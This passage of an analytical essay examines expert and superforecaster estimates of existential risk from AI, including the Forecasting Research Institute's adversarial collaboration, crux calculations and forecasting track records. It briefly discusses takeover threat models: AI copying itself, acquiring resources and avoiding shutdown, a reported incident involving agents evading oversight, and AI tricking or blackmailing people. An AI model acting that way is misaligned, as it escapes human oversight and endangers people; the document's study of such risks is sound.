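However, reporting 0.22% is not an exaggeration. It is the mean, which is the correct figure to bet on, just as it would be for estimates from a group of researchers who are equally likely to be right.

Averaging many forecasts cancels out their errors only if the errors point in different directions. If ten people weigh themselves on a scale that reads two kilograms too heavy, their average is also two kilograms too heavy. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the XPT's published medians may influence later tournaments. A participant who earns money by predicting other people's answers can start from the old median, so future estimates might agree more closely even if no one has learned anything about AI.

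They mention that forecasters might also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but they find those reasons less persuasive and leave them out. An obvious one is that people who build AI for a living have a motive to believe it is safe. Without an account of both kinds of bias, nobody can be sure whether to raise or lower an estimate, or say by how much.

### What a government owes the people it restricts

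Narayanan and Kapoor leave out reasons for underestimation because they think the burden of proof falls mainly on one side. A government that limits people's freedom owes them an explanation, unlike someone who predicts the winner of a horse race. In their view, it should not base those limits on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

Their example is a ban on releasing AI models that anyone can download and modify. Companies, researchers and hobbyists would lose something valuable, and the government would have to explain why. They could not evaluate the claim that "experts think there is a 10% chance of extinction" if the experts cannot explain the 10%. Supporters of the ban must therefore defend their figure, including against the charge that it is too high, while opponents don't have to defend a low one.

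Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that the numbers help officials understand expert opinion. Experts were bewildered when Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called her views techno-optimistic because her P(doom) was only 15%. They think this shows how vague fears turn into precise-looking numbers and then back into vague impressions.

A reader's comment under their essay adds a problem that asteroid estimates do not have. An asteroid estimate can leave out any attempt to deflect the asteroid, so it shows what happens if nobody acts. AI has no such baseline, because companies already try to make their systems controllable as part of making a good product. Many estimates probably also include a guess about what governments will do. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is 5% without regulation and 0.5% with it, and considers regulation 90% likely:

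0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.95%

Suppose the existential risk from AI is 5% if a government does not regulate and much lower if it does. A forecaster who thinks regulation is very likely could correctly report a risk below one percent, but a government that dropped its plans to regulate because of that report would raise the risk to 5%. To make its decision, the government needed the risk with regulation and the risk without it, and it received only an average of the two, weighted by how likely regulation was.

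The argument about burden has a weakness, though. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are not only unnecessary but "likely to increase x-risk". Another commenter on the essay asks how they can know this if nobody can estimate the risk. They claim only that the risk would probably rise, not by how much, and people can sometimes know that something makes an accident more likely without knowing how likely the accident is. But the claim still needs evidence, and a critic could reject it as reasonably as Narayanan and Kapoor reject an estimate of ten percent.

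A company building a system that might kill everyone imposes a danger on people, just as a government imposes a restriction. Those people have not agreed to the danger, and they could also demand reasons. Someone who gives their safety the same weight as the company's freedom will think both sides have to justify themselves. This reply supports restricting the most dangerous projects better than it supports a general restriction, because the government would still have to show which systems pose the danger.

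*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) treats expert disagreement as a reason to regulate. Leading experts such as Hinton and LeCun differ so widely that at least one group must be fundamentally wrong. That is a good reason to find out more and to take inexpensive precautions, but it does not show which precautions would work or how much to spend on them.

Others argue that uncertainty itself justifies a minimum figure. *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* holds that nobody can reasonably give less than a 1% chance that people will develop, within a decade, technology that humanity might not survive. A critic replied in the comments that the chance for any given decade should start far below 1% and rise only with evidence. Even if the 1% is accepted, the risk of extinction would be lower, perhaps much lower, because the 1% is only the chance that the technology is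 developed.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that would help across a range of possible risk levels, even if the true risk is negligible. Many people who put the risk at 10% could support such policies too. The two sides disagree about measures that make sense only if the risk is high, such as stopping AI development.

### Pascal's wager

Very high stakes can make even a doubtful probability decisive. Calculating expected loss requires a value for what would be lost, and Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the formula does not supply an agreed value for humanity's future. Some people value the future so highly, because of everyone who might ever live, that they always put preventing extinction first. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God however unlikely God's existence is, because an eternity in hell would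 be infinitely bad.

If extinction is treated as an infinite loss, its probability does not affect the expected loss, since 1% of infinity and a trillionth of infinity are both infinite. This assumption also does not support caution about AI in particular. There is some tiny chance that AI would prevent a different kind of extinction, so not building it also has an infinite expected loss.

With finite stakes the probability matters again. A one-in-a-trillion chance that everyone will die means only 0.008 expected deaths, against 80 million for a 1% chance. Gowers, who is very unsure about the size of the risk, reasons with finite numbers of this kind. The comparison to Pascal therefore applies to anyone who says that the size of the probability makes no difference, but it does not refute people who think the risk is 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a 1% risk would have drastic implications,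 so they want strong evidence before a government accepts such an estimate.

In *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (Pluralistic, 2026), the writer Cory Doctorow applies the comparison to Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who calls it wildly irresponsible not to guard against superhuman AI. Doctorow asks how anyone would know they had lost the bet. If the industry spends trillions more and superhuman AI still does not appear, a believer can always say that it needs to spend a little more. It is fair to ask for predictions that could fail. Forecasts with a deadline, such as Hubinger's, meet that demand, but predictions of extinction at some unspecified time do not.

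### Whether a probability for a unique event means anything

The strictest critics would reject every figure, even a very low one. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of opinions about AI risk, records two speakers who argue that a valid probability requires past occurrences and a known mechanism, so no probability for AI doom is valid.

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* answers the claim that no number is justified. Suppose engineers conclude that people are "very unlikely" to reach Mars by 2050. They would also use that phrase for reaching Pluto or the Andromeda Galaxy, although Andromeda would require new physics. They could invent a phrase for each degree of unlikelihood, but "5%" is clearer, and a space agency can distinguish it from 25%.

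Alexander's best argument is that good forecasters' probabilities are accurate enough to be useful. When Samotsvety gives a 17% chance that a president will be impeached, past experience suggests that events with that forecast happen about 17% of the time, and an oil trader would do better to use the number than to guess. If someone insists that the number is not really a probability, Alexander offers to call it a "shmrobability" and use it in exactly the same way. He puts the chance that AI will destroy all humans before 2100 at 20%.

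This shows that a forecast about a single event can be meaningful and useful, but not that the 20% is as good as the 17%. The 17% is trustworthy because there are many similar political questions with known answers, and there are none for AI extinction. Alexander accepts that people hold probabilities about AI more lightly, but thinks a number is still the best way to express such an opinion. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander about the principle, but object to what governments might do with the number.

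Alexander also argues that a probability does not have to convey how much someone knows. Each outcome should get 50% whether the object is a fair coin, a coin with an unknown bias or a mysterious object with two possible outcomes. By the same reasoning, someone who knows nothing about AI should put the chance that it could destroy the world at 50%, and anyone who rejects that figure must know something relevant, such as that most technologies have not destroyed the world.

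Treating the possibilities as equally likely works for the coins but is doubtful for AI, because the answer depends on how the outcomes are divided. A person with no knowledge who considers "AI kills everyone" and "AI doesn't" would give the first a 50% chance. Dividing the outcomes into "AI kills everyone", "AI kills some people" and "AI kills nobody" lowers that to 33%. The podcast episode *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability* criticises the 50% figure along with the rest of Alexander's defence. Masrani's *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* proposes doing without such probabilities. People would instead suggest courses of action, criticise them, and choose the one that best survives the criticism. That is a sensible way to improve a plan, but two people can still disagree about whether a criticism is strong enough to rule it out, and they may need some measure of likelihood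 to explain why.

Hickman (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. She worked for the forecasting site Metaculus and, before that, for the Forecasting Research Institute. She first argues that Narayanan and Kapoor make forecasts too. If they call a risk "negligible" or say that a restriction would increase it, a policymaker will want to know how small the risk is and how large the increase would be.

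She also shows how people can use numbers to find where they disagree. In her example, a sceptic puts the risk from AI at one in a million and another person puts it at 10%. The sceptic gives a 1% chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will shut down the American power grid for a day, while the other person gives it 80%. If the attack happened, the sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk to one in a thousand, while the other person, who largely expected the attack, would raise theirs only to 10.2%.

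Hickman's example also shows something she does not mention, which is that numbers can expose a contradiction. The sceptic gives the attack a 1% chance and would then put the risk at one in a thousand. This route alone contributes:

0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001, or one in 100,000

That is already ten times the sceptic's stated total. If the sceptic had said "extremely unlikely" before the attack and "very unlikely" after it, nobody would have noticed the inconsistency. Consistent numbers can still be far from the truth, but mistakes are easier to find in numbers than in phrases like these.

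Hickman points out that nuclear escalation also lacks much of a reference class, since only one war has involved nuclear weapons, yet people still have to judge whether a particular move would make it more likely. She also describes how Metaculus users gave a 34% chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine in mid-December 2021 and raised it to 70% overnight on 11 February 2022, while newspapers published conflicting predictions. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is a good example of a forecast that responded to news, but people forecasting AI extinction have no precedent like Russia's earlier invasion of Ukraine and can't check their forecasts within weeks.

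### What the critics of 2026 claim

Hubinger's forecast of more than 10% drew new criticism in September 2026. Shendruk comes closest to calling such numbers meaningless, describing P(doom) as "a hunch with a percent sign". But a hunch can be right or wrong, and most of her argument is about missing data, which makes a number unreliable rather than meaningless. Her complaint that combining baseless numbers yields another baseless number is also about accuracy.

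*‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science* (Wright, 2026) also argues that the numbers are unreliable, because nobody has a formula for the odds and a percentage makes a personal opinion look objective. Wright notes that Hubinger had earlier put the chance of existential risk from AI at around 80%. That figure need not conflict with Hubinger's later, lower estimate, since the two may cover different outcomes and periods, but a reader who sees only the percentages could easily think that Hubinger had become much less worried.

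Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, accepts that probabilities can help people compare beliefs and update them. He objects to giving them to the public, because people will assume that a percentage from a senior researcher rests on expertise and evidence. Gold wants researchers to explain how things could go wrong and leave out the number. That would avoid false precision, but the warnings would be as vague as Coxon's "could kill us all".

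Cantrill (2026) argues in *The contagion of fear* that experts who raise an alarm must justify it. Cantrill draws this conclusion from a prank in which, as a first-year student, Cantrill and some friends told a crowded computer lab that a virus was spreading. People switched off their machines and lost their work, and some would not believe afterwards that it had been a prank. The argument resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's burden of proof, but it covers anyone who frightens the public, not only governments that restrict people, and it would apply equally to a warning with no number in it.

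Benthall thinks the danger is poorly defined. Risk analysts multiply the probability of a hazard by the value and vulnerability of what is exposed to it. If AI helps someone make a virus that kills everyone, Benthall would call the virus the hazard, and experts on disease would know more about it than AI researchers. Defining the outcome and the cause precisely would answer much of this complaint, which is not an objection to probabilities as such.

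Harford doubts that an accurate number would be much use. A maker of mainframe computers once forecast the world's demand for computing power without asking what kind of machine would supply it. Even with a perfect forecast, the company would not have known to expect laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a government could have a correct P(doom) and still have no idea which danger to prepare for.

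Some critics reject the extinction forecasts without claiming that no number is justified. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, disputes the prediction itself, and so argues for a low estimate rather than against giving one. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, rejects the idea of superintelligence but still wants governments to intervene because AI companies are running reckless experiments in pursuit of it. Officials could accept that reason without agreeing on any probability of extinction.

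## What the two camps disagree about

Superforecasters and experts spent four months discussing existential risk in the XPT, and Karger and colleagues found that neither side materially changed the other's views. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group and only AI risk, recruiting 11 people who were sceptical about existential risk from AI and 11 who were concerned about it. The two groups spent eight weeks trying to find out why they disagreed and what evidence would change their minds, a method known as adversarial collaboration. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) published the study in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

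The institute chose the participants because they disagreed. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field, and the institute expected them to give figures above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, recommended many of them. This design left out people with estimates in between, so the study can help explain why the two camps disagree, but it can't show how common each view is.

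The forecasts were for an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100, in the study's narrow sense of extinction or unrecoverable collapse:

| Group | Median hours worked | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 80 | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 31 | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The ranges do not overlap, although two of the sceptics finished above one percent, at 1.1% and 2%.

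The debate contributed little to the small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4 that spring. One went from 60% to 30%. A sceptic who doubled their estimate explained that most of the others had given higher ones.

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the gap: that the groups had not understood each other's arguments, that they expected different things by 2030, that they expected different things in the longer run, and that they disagreed about matters much broader than AI.

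### Whether the groups understood each other

Some readers of the XPT results had suspected that superforecasters did not know the arguments. In the new study, the sceptics read recommended essays on AI risk, and most attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Moderators ran about 35 one-hour video calls in which a sceptic and a concerned participant each had to summarise the other's position.

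At the end, participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and each group's list of the other side's arguments closely matched that side's own list. Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate evidence" against misunderstanding in one part of their report and "strong evidence" in another. "Moderate" seems right, because a person can summarise an argument correctly without having thought hard about whether it is true, and some participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them.

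### What a crux is worth

If the groups differed mainly about the near future, events before 2030 should bring their estimates closer together. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes and turned the most promising into forecasting questions. For each question, participants estimated the probability that the answer would be yes, and the probability of existential catastrophe if it was. The organisers then calculated the probability of catastrophe if the answer was no.

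The report's example is a concerned participant who starts at 25% and finds an event with a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. These must average out to the starting figure:

0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%

A participant who expects their future forecasts to average 15% should forecast 15% now. During the study, one sceptic guessed that events in the next seven years had a 50% chance of changing the sceptic's forecast, almost certainly upwards. The sceptic realised that the current forecast was therefore probably too low and raised it tenfold.

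The value of a crux is how much the answer should improve the participant's logarithmic score. If p is the estimate before the answer and q the estimate after it, the expected improvement is:

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

For the example, this is 0.123 if the event happens and 0.0057 if it doesn't. Weighting each by its probability gives the value of the question:

0.20 × 0.123 + 0.80 × 0.0057 ≈ 0.029

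Knowing for certain whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe would be worth 0.562 to the same person, so resolving this crux is worth about 5% as much. The answer that would lower their estimate from 25% to 6.2% is unlikely, and the more likely answer would change it by less than five percentage points.

For the median concerned participant, the single best question was worth 5.3% as much as perfect knowledge, and for the median sceptic 9.5%. In the report's example, a sceptic starts with an estimate of 1% and moves to either 3.4% or 0.4%, depending on the answer. So even a question of modest value can determine whether a person's estimate is above or below one percent.

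### Why the best crux closes so little of the gap

A crux can be informative without bringing the two camps closer together, because both might change their estimates in the same direction. The question expected to reduce disagreement most was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could do three things: plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being switched off "in the wild".

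The report follows a typical pair, a sceptic with the alias Blake and a concerned participant with the alias Yael:

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Estimate if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Estimate if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

A yes would push them further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. They would come closer only if the answer was no. The organisers combined the two forecasts into a 22% chance of yes, which gives an expected gap of:

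0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6

That is about one percentage point less than before. (The published reduction is slightly larger, 5.35% of the gap, because Rosenberg and colleagues measured disagreement with a logarithmic formula.)

Even this small reduction comes only from Blake and Yael's disagreement about how likely a yes is. By Yael's own probabilities, the expected gap after the answer is still 22.7 points, since people with consistent beliefs can't expect new evidence to move their estimates in a particular direction. Blake thinks a yes is less likely, and so expects Yael to end up less worried. If two people agreed on the probability of every event before 2030, they could each learn a lot from those events and still not expect the gap between them to shrink.

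A sceptic at 0.1% also cannot consistently see more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. And 2030 is seventy years before the deadline, so the most important evidence may come later. There may also be better questions that nobody in the study thought of.

The two groups also wanted different evidence. The median concerned participant would lower their estimate of the risk to 2% if experts agreed on a theoretical solution to the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, but the median sceptic would not change theirs. The sceptics were more interested in progress towards technologies that could kill everyone, and in AI systems that sought power in the real world. Some popular topics, including whether American economic growth would average 4% a year, had no value to the median person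 in either group.

### What answers by 2030 would change

The best-known incident so far, the Hugging Face break-in, does not settle the METR question. It is relevant to acquiring resources and avoiding oversight, but it does not show that OpenAI's agents could copy themselves and keep running while people tried to shut them down. The question requires an evaluator to find all three abilities, in real conditions or a close simulation.

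People may also disagree about what a yes would mean. A sceptic using the alias James pointed out that a model might only barely have the three abilities, and that the finding would probably lead people to improve their safeguards. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement thought one criterion was much harder than the others for leading models, which need specialised hardware, and compared meeting it to work for a team of engineers. A yes would even reassure some concerned participants, because it would show that evaluators were catching dangerous abilities in time.

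Participants also forecast whether AI would solve one of a list of famous mathematical problems by 2030. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%. Neither group thought the result would change their estimate of catastrophe much. The median sceptic's estimate was 0.12% if AI solved one of the problems and 0.10% if it didn't. The concerned group's estimate was lower if AI solved one, at 20% against about 24%. These were ten-minute forecasts from 2023, and participants might react more strongly to the real event than they predicted.

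There is direct evidence that such predictions are unreliable. When concerned participants spent ten minutes estimating the probability of existential catastrophe if AI caused two escalating disasters, their median answer was 37%. When they spent about an hour on nearly the same question, it was 17%.

### The speed of progress

Both groups thought powerful AI was likely by 2100, but they disagreed about what would follow. Asked whether AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by then, the median sceptic gave a 90% chance and the median concerned participant 88%. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045. The median sceptic expected this in 2450, and three sceptics said it would never happen.

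The sceptics expected the last few percent of tasks to take a long time, as they have with self-driving cars. They also thought AI would need capable robots to gain real power, and that people would be slow to adopt it. The concerned group replied that AI could speed up its own development and could pay, trick or blackmail people into doing physical work.

The disagreement about timing also shows in forecasts of a broader set of disasters, from extinction to a collapse in human well-being:

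| When one of these disasters happens | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 70% | 60% |

The sceptics' figures add up to more than 100% because each is a separate median. The sceptics are more worried than the other camp about the period after 2100, so part of the apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous is about when it would become dangerous.

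Faster economic growth would not resolve the disagreement, though. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, against 2% among the sceptics, and every concerned participant's forecast was higher than every sceptic's. But of the 22 participants, ten thought such growth would indicate higher risk, eight lower risk and four neither. Some saw it as evidence that AI had become dangerously powerful, and others as evidence that people had learned to control it.

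### What AI would want

The two groups differ far more about the motives of AI than about those of the people who might use it. The widest gap in the study concerned AI deliberately killing everyone, which the concerned group put at 12% by 2100 and the sceptics at about 0.015%, a factor of 800. For people using AI to cause extinction, the medians were 0.5% and 0.03%, a factor of less than 20.

The sceptics argued that an AI could have many different goals, few of which require human extinction. Blake compared humanity's position to that of cockroaches, which people kill in their homes but don't try to hunt down everywhere on Earth. Others argued that violence is risky and takes a lot of resources, and that AI trained on human writing would probably pick up human values.

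Concerned participants answered that AI would not need to hate people to harm them. It might take the land and energy that people use, or remove people because they could interfere with its plans. One participant also doubted that learning from human data makes a system think like a human, since a person can predict an animal's behaviour without thinking like the animal.

People have driven many species extinct without trying to, which weakens the cockroach comparison. But the comparison does show that the concerned side has to explain why a system that ignores human interests would kill everyone, when it might do terrible damage and still leave survivors. The groups' estimates were closer for disasters with survivors than for extinction.

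### How hard it is to kill everyone

The institute also asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The sceptics' median was 1% and the concerned group's was 32%. That is a 32-fold difference, compared with about 170-fold for existential catastrophe. The difficulty of killing the last survivors therefore explains a substantial part of the gap, but most people in the two groups would still disagree strongly if the question did not require killing them.

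The focus on extinction can also hide differences within a camp. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024) summarises the study. In a comment on it, Ryan Greenblatt wrote that his estimates were similar to the concerned group's, except that he thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general. By that ratio, someone who put such outcomes at 20% would put extinction at 4%.

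### How society would respond

The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, whether by choice, because of cost or for some other reason. The concerned group gave this 4%. Sceptics expected people to notice danger and act on it. Concerned participants thought that companies were already neglecting simple precautions and that competition between countries would make restraint harder.

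Yet the concerned group was the one that responded to political news during the study. Its members had predicted that even a substantial package of American AI policies would lower their estimates only slightly (a median of 20% with the policies and about 23% without). But several of them then lowered their estimates considerably because officials were paying attention. Society's response may be a more important crux than their answers to specific policy questions suggest.

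### How modest differences multiply

Sceptics often said that many separate things would have to go wrong before AI could kill everyone, while concerned participants said that many things would have to go right for people to survive. The sceptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments in general, because the world is usually more complicated than the theory.

Carlsmith's six stages, which multiply to 5.1%, show how much room such arguments leave for disagreement. Suppose someone accepts the structure but halves every probability:

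5.1% / 2⁶ = 5.1% / 64 = 0.08%

The two would have an ordinary difference of opinion at any single stage, such as 40% against 20%. Differences of this kind, compounded over several stages, could produce the study's whole gap. Someone who gives each of six stages a 76% probability ends up at 19%, and someone who gives each 33% ends up at 0.13%. These are close to the two groups' respective final medians.

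Small differences at each stage multiply into a very large gap only if they point the same way. Suppose two people differ by a factor of two at each of six stages, and a coin toss decides who gives the higher figure each time. Their final estimates would be within a factor of four of each other 78% of the time, and would differ by a factor of 64 only 3% of the time. A very large gap therefore suggests that a general attitude, such as trust in institutions or a belief that the world changes slowly, is pushing all of a person's answers in one direction.

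Uncertainty about the stages adds another complication, even for one person. Imagine that each of six stages is equally likely to deserve 20% or 80%, independently of the others. The average for each stage is 50%, so the mean of the product is:

0.5⁶ = 1.6%

But in the middle case three stages are high and three are low, which gives:

0.8³ × 0.2³ = 0.4%

This person can truthfully say both that the risk is probably below one percent and that the mean estimate is above it. Alex Bates made a similar argument about Carlsmith's model in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*. When the probability of each stage is uncertain, most possible worlds are fairly safe, and a minority of very dangerous ones raise the mean. The mean also depends on how the uncertainties are correlated. If the six stages in the example are either all 20% or all 80%, the mean rises to 13%.

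### Unfamiliarity, company and worldview

Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, gives the best evidence that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and analysed 111 responses. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as resources and self-preservation.

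Field found two clusters of beliefs. Some experts see AI as a tool that people can control, and others see it as an agent that people may not be able to control. Among people who knew about "scalable oversight" (supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of those who didn't know about it.

However, the link between knowledge and concern is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Some of that correlation may come from the safety researchers in the sample, who know the vocabulary because they chose to work on AI risk. Field also gave each participant one of four short texts, of which three were warnings about technology and one was an ordinary news article.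 None changed participants' opinions significantly. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the sceptics in the institute's study spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and barely changed their views either.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* shows that newcomers to the subject can change their estimates. It surveyed a Harvard audience at a talk and discussion with Nate Soares, who co-wrote both the survey and the book under discussion. After the event, 60% of those who had known only a little about the subject gave a higher estimate and none gave a lower one. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. But before the event, people who knew more had not given significantly different estimates from people who knew less. In that audience, hearing one persuasive speaker mattered more than prior knowledge, and some people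 may have felt pressure to agree.

Social influence is harder to measure. In the institute's study, of the questions that would be resolved before 2030, the most valuable to each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median concerned participant would lower their estimate to 6% if three of five named AI safety researchers halved theirs, while the median sceptic would not change theirs. The sceptics cared more about whether superforecasters became worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly treated their peers' opinions as a sign of new evidence rather than giving in to pressure. Even so, two groups that trust different people can hear the same news and still disagree.

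A difference in worldview that extends beyond AI fits more of the evidence. It would explain why the two groups did not converge even though they understood each other, and why each group's answers leaned the same way on so many questions. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would end a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that people would go on living safely alongside something more intelligent than themselves.

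*Why They Disagree*, a study from the business school INSEAD, analysed podcast debates and attributed the split to different beliefs about cause and effect. Some speakers think engineers can design complex systems to behave as intended, while others expect behaviour to emerge that nobody planned. Differences in moral values mattered little. This is encouraging, because beliefs about how systems behave are easier to test than values.

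Adversarial collaborations on other subjects can also fail to produce agreement. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of participating scholars described some change in their beliefs, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated. Most of the institute's questions will have answers by the end of 2030, which will show whose short-term forecasts were better. The groups would still have to decide how much weight to give that result when judging forecasts for 2100.

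## What forecasting records show about whom to trust

Many of the XPT's 172 questions had deadlines within a few years, and 38 had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute then graded the forecasts to find out whether people who are good at predicting the near future share a view of the long-run dangers. If superforecasters had been clearly more accurate than the experts, for example, readers would have had a reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for extinction from AI to the experts' 3%.

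### The first 38 answers

Both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters made the larger mistake. The institute published the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
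| Score on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These four results support the experts' picture of AI, but less strongly than four independent results would, because the same improvement in language models lay behind all of them. If they count as one event, that event was between two and four times as likely if the experts were right as if the superforecasters were. If the results were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely if the experts were right, which is the figure we get by dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' for each result and multiplying the four ratios.

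Superforecasters did better than experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

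Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A sample of the educated public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which is roughly like ranking third from the bottom in a class of a hundred.

Individual forecasters could not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Neither rule helps with extinction, which has no past record to continue.

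Combining forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing a type of forecaster did. The median of the participants' answers was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's answers. This is a reason to give a group's median more weight than a famous person's P(doom). However, a median cannot correct an error that most of the group shares, as happened on the AI questions.

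### Accuracy and views on extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared participants' accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The more accurate forecasters did not give noticeably higher or lower estimates than the others.

Neither sceptics nor worried experts can therefore claim that the better short-run forecasters in the XPT tended to agree with them.

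However, the result does not show that forecasting skill is irrelevant to long-run risk. A score on 38 questions reflects luck as well as skill, and luck hides correlations. Suppose the true correlation between skill and concern is 0.3, and only a quarter of the variation in scores comes from skill. The expected correlation between scores and concern is then:

0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15

In a group of 169 people, correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction often arise by chance, so this one could easily have gone undetected in the tournament. The participants were also similarly skilled, which makes any effect of skill harder to detect.

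The mixture of questions could also hide a connection between accuracy and concern about AI. Someone who assumes that the world changes slowly will do well on questions about rare events and badly on questions about AI benchmarks, and will probably give a low estimate of extinction risk. Someone who expects rapid change will have the opposite strengths. If the two effects cancel, overall accuracy won't correlate with concern, even if the people who foresaw AI's progress were more worried.

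Even a strong correlation would have needed careful interpretation, because forecasters who habitually predict that nothing will happen usually score well over three years, and the same habit leads them to give low estimates of extinction. Their scores would not show whether the habit is reliable over eighty years.

Individual forecasters with good records also disagree. In comments published with the forecasting team Samotsvety's 2024 estimates, one member gave a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years. This member put the chance of a million deaths due to AI at 70% if superintelligence arrived and 20% if it did not:

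0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40%

A million deaths is far short of a global catastrophe, but someone who makes this forecast expects more than minor problems. Another member described going back and forth between 0.2% and 20%.

The next group of XPT questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The answers will also show whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on extinction from other forecasters.

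### Errors about capability and errors about harm

Forecasters went on underestimating AI progress after the XPT. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

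| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI can complete with 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
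| AI solves a major open maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic than most forecasters on both benchmarks in the table. He thinks one mistake was misreading how scores grow. If a score doubles at regular intervals, it goes from 10% to 20% in one interval, but someone who has just watched a score rise from 2% to 4% might expect it to go from 10% to only 12%.

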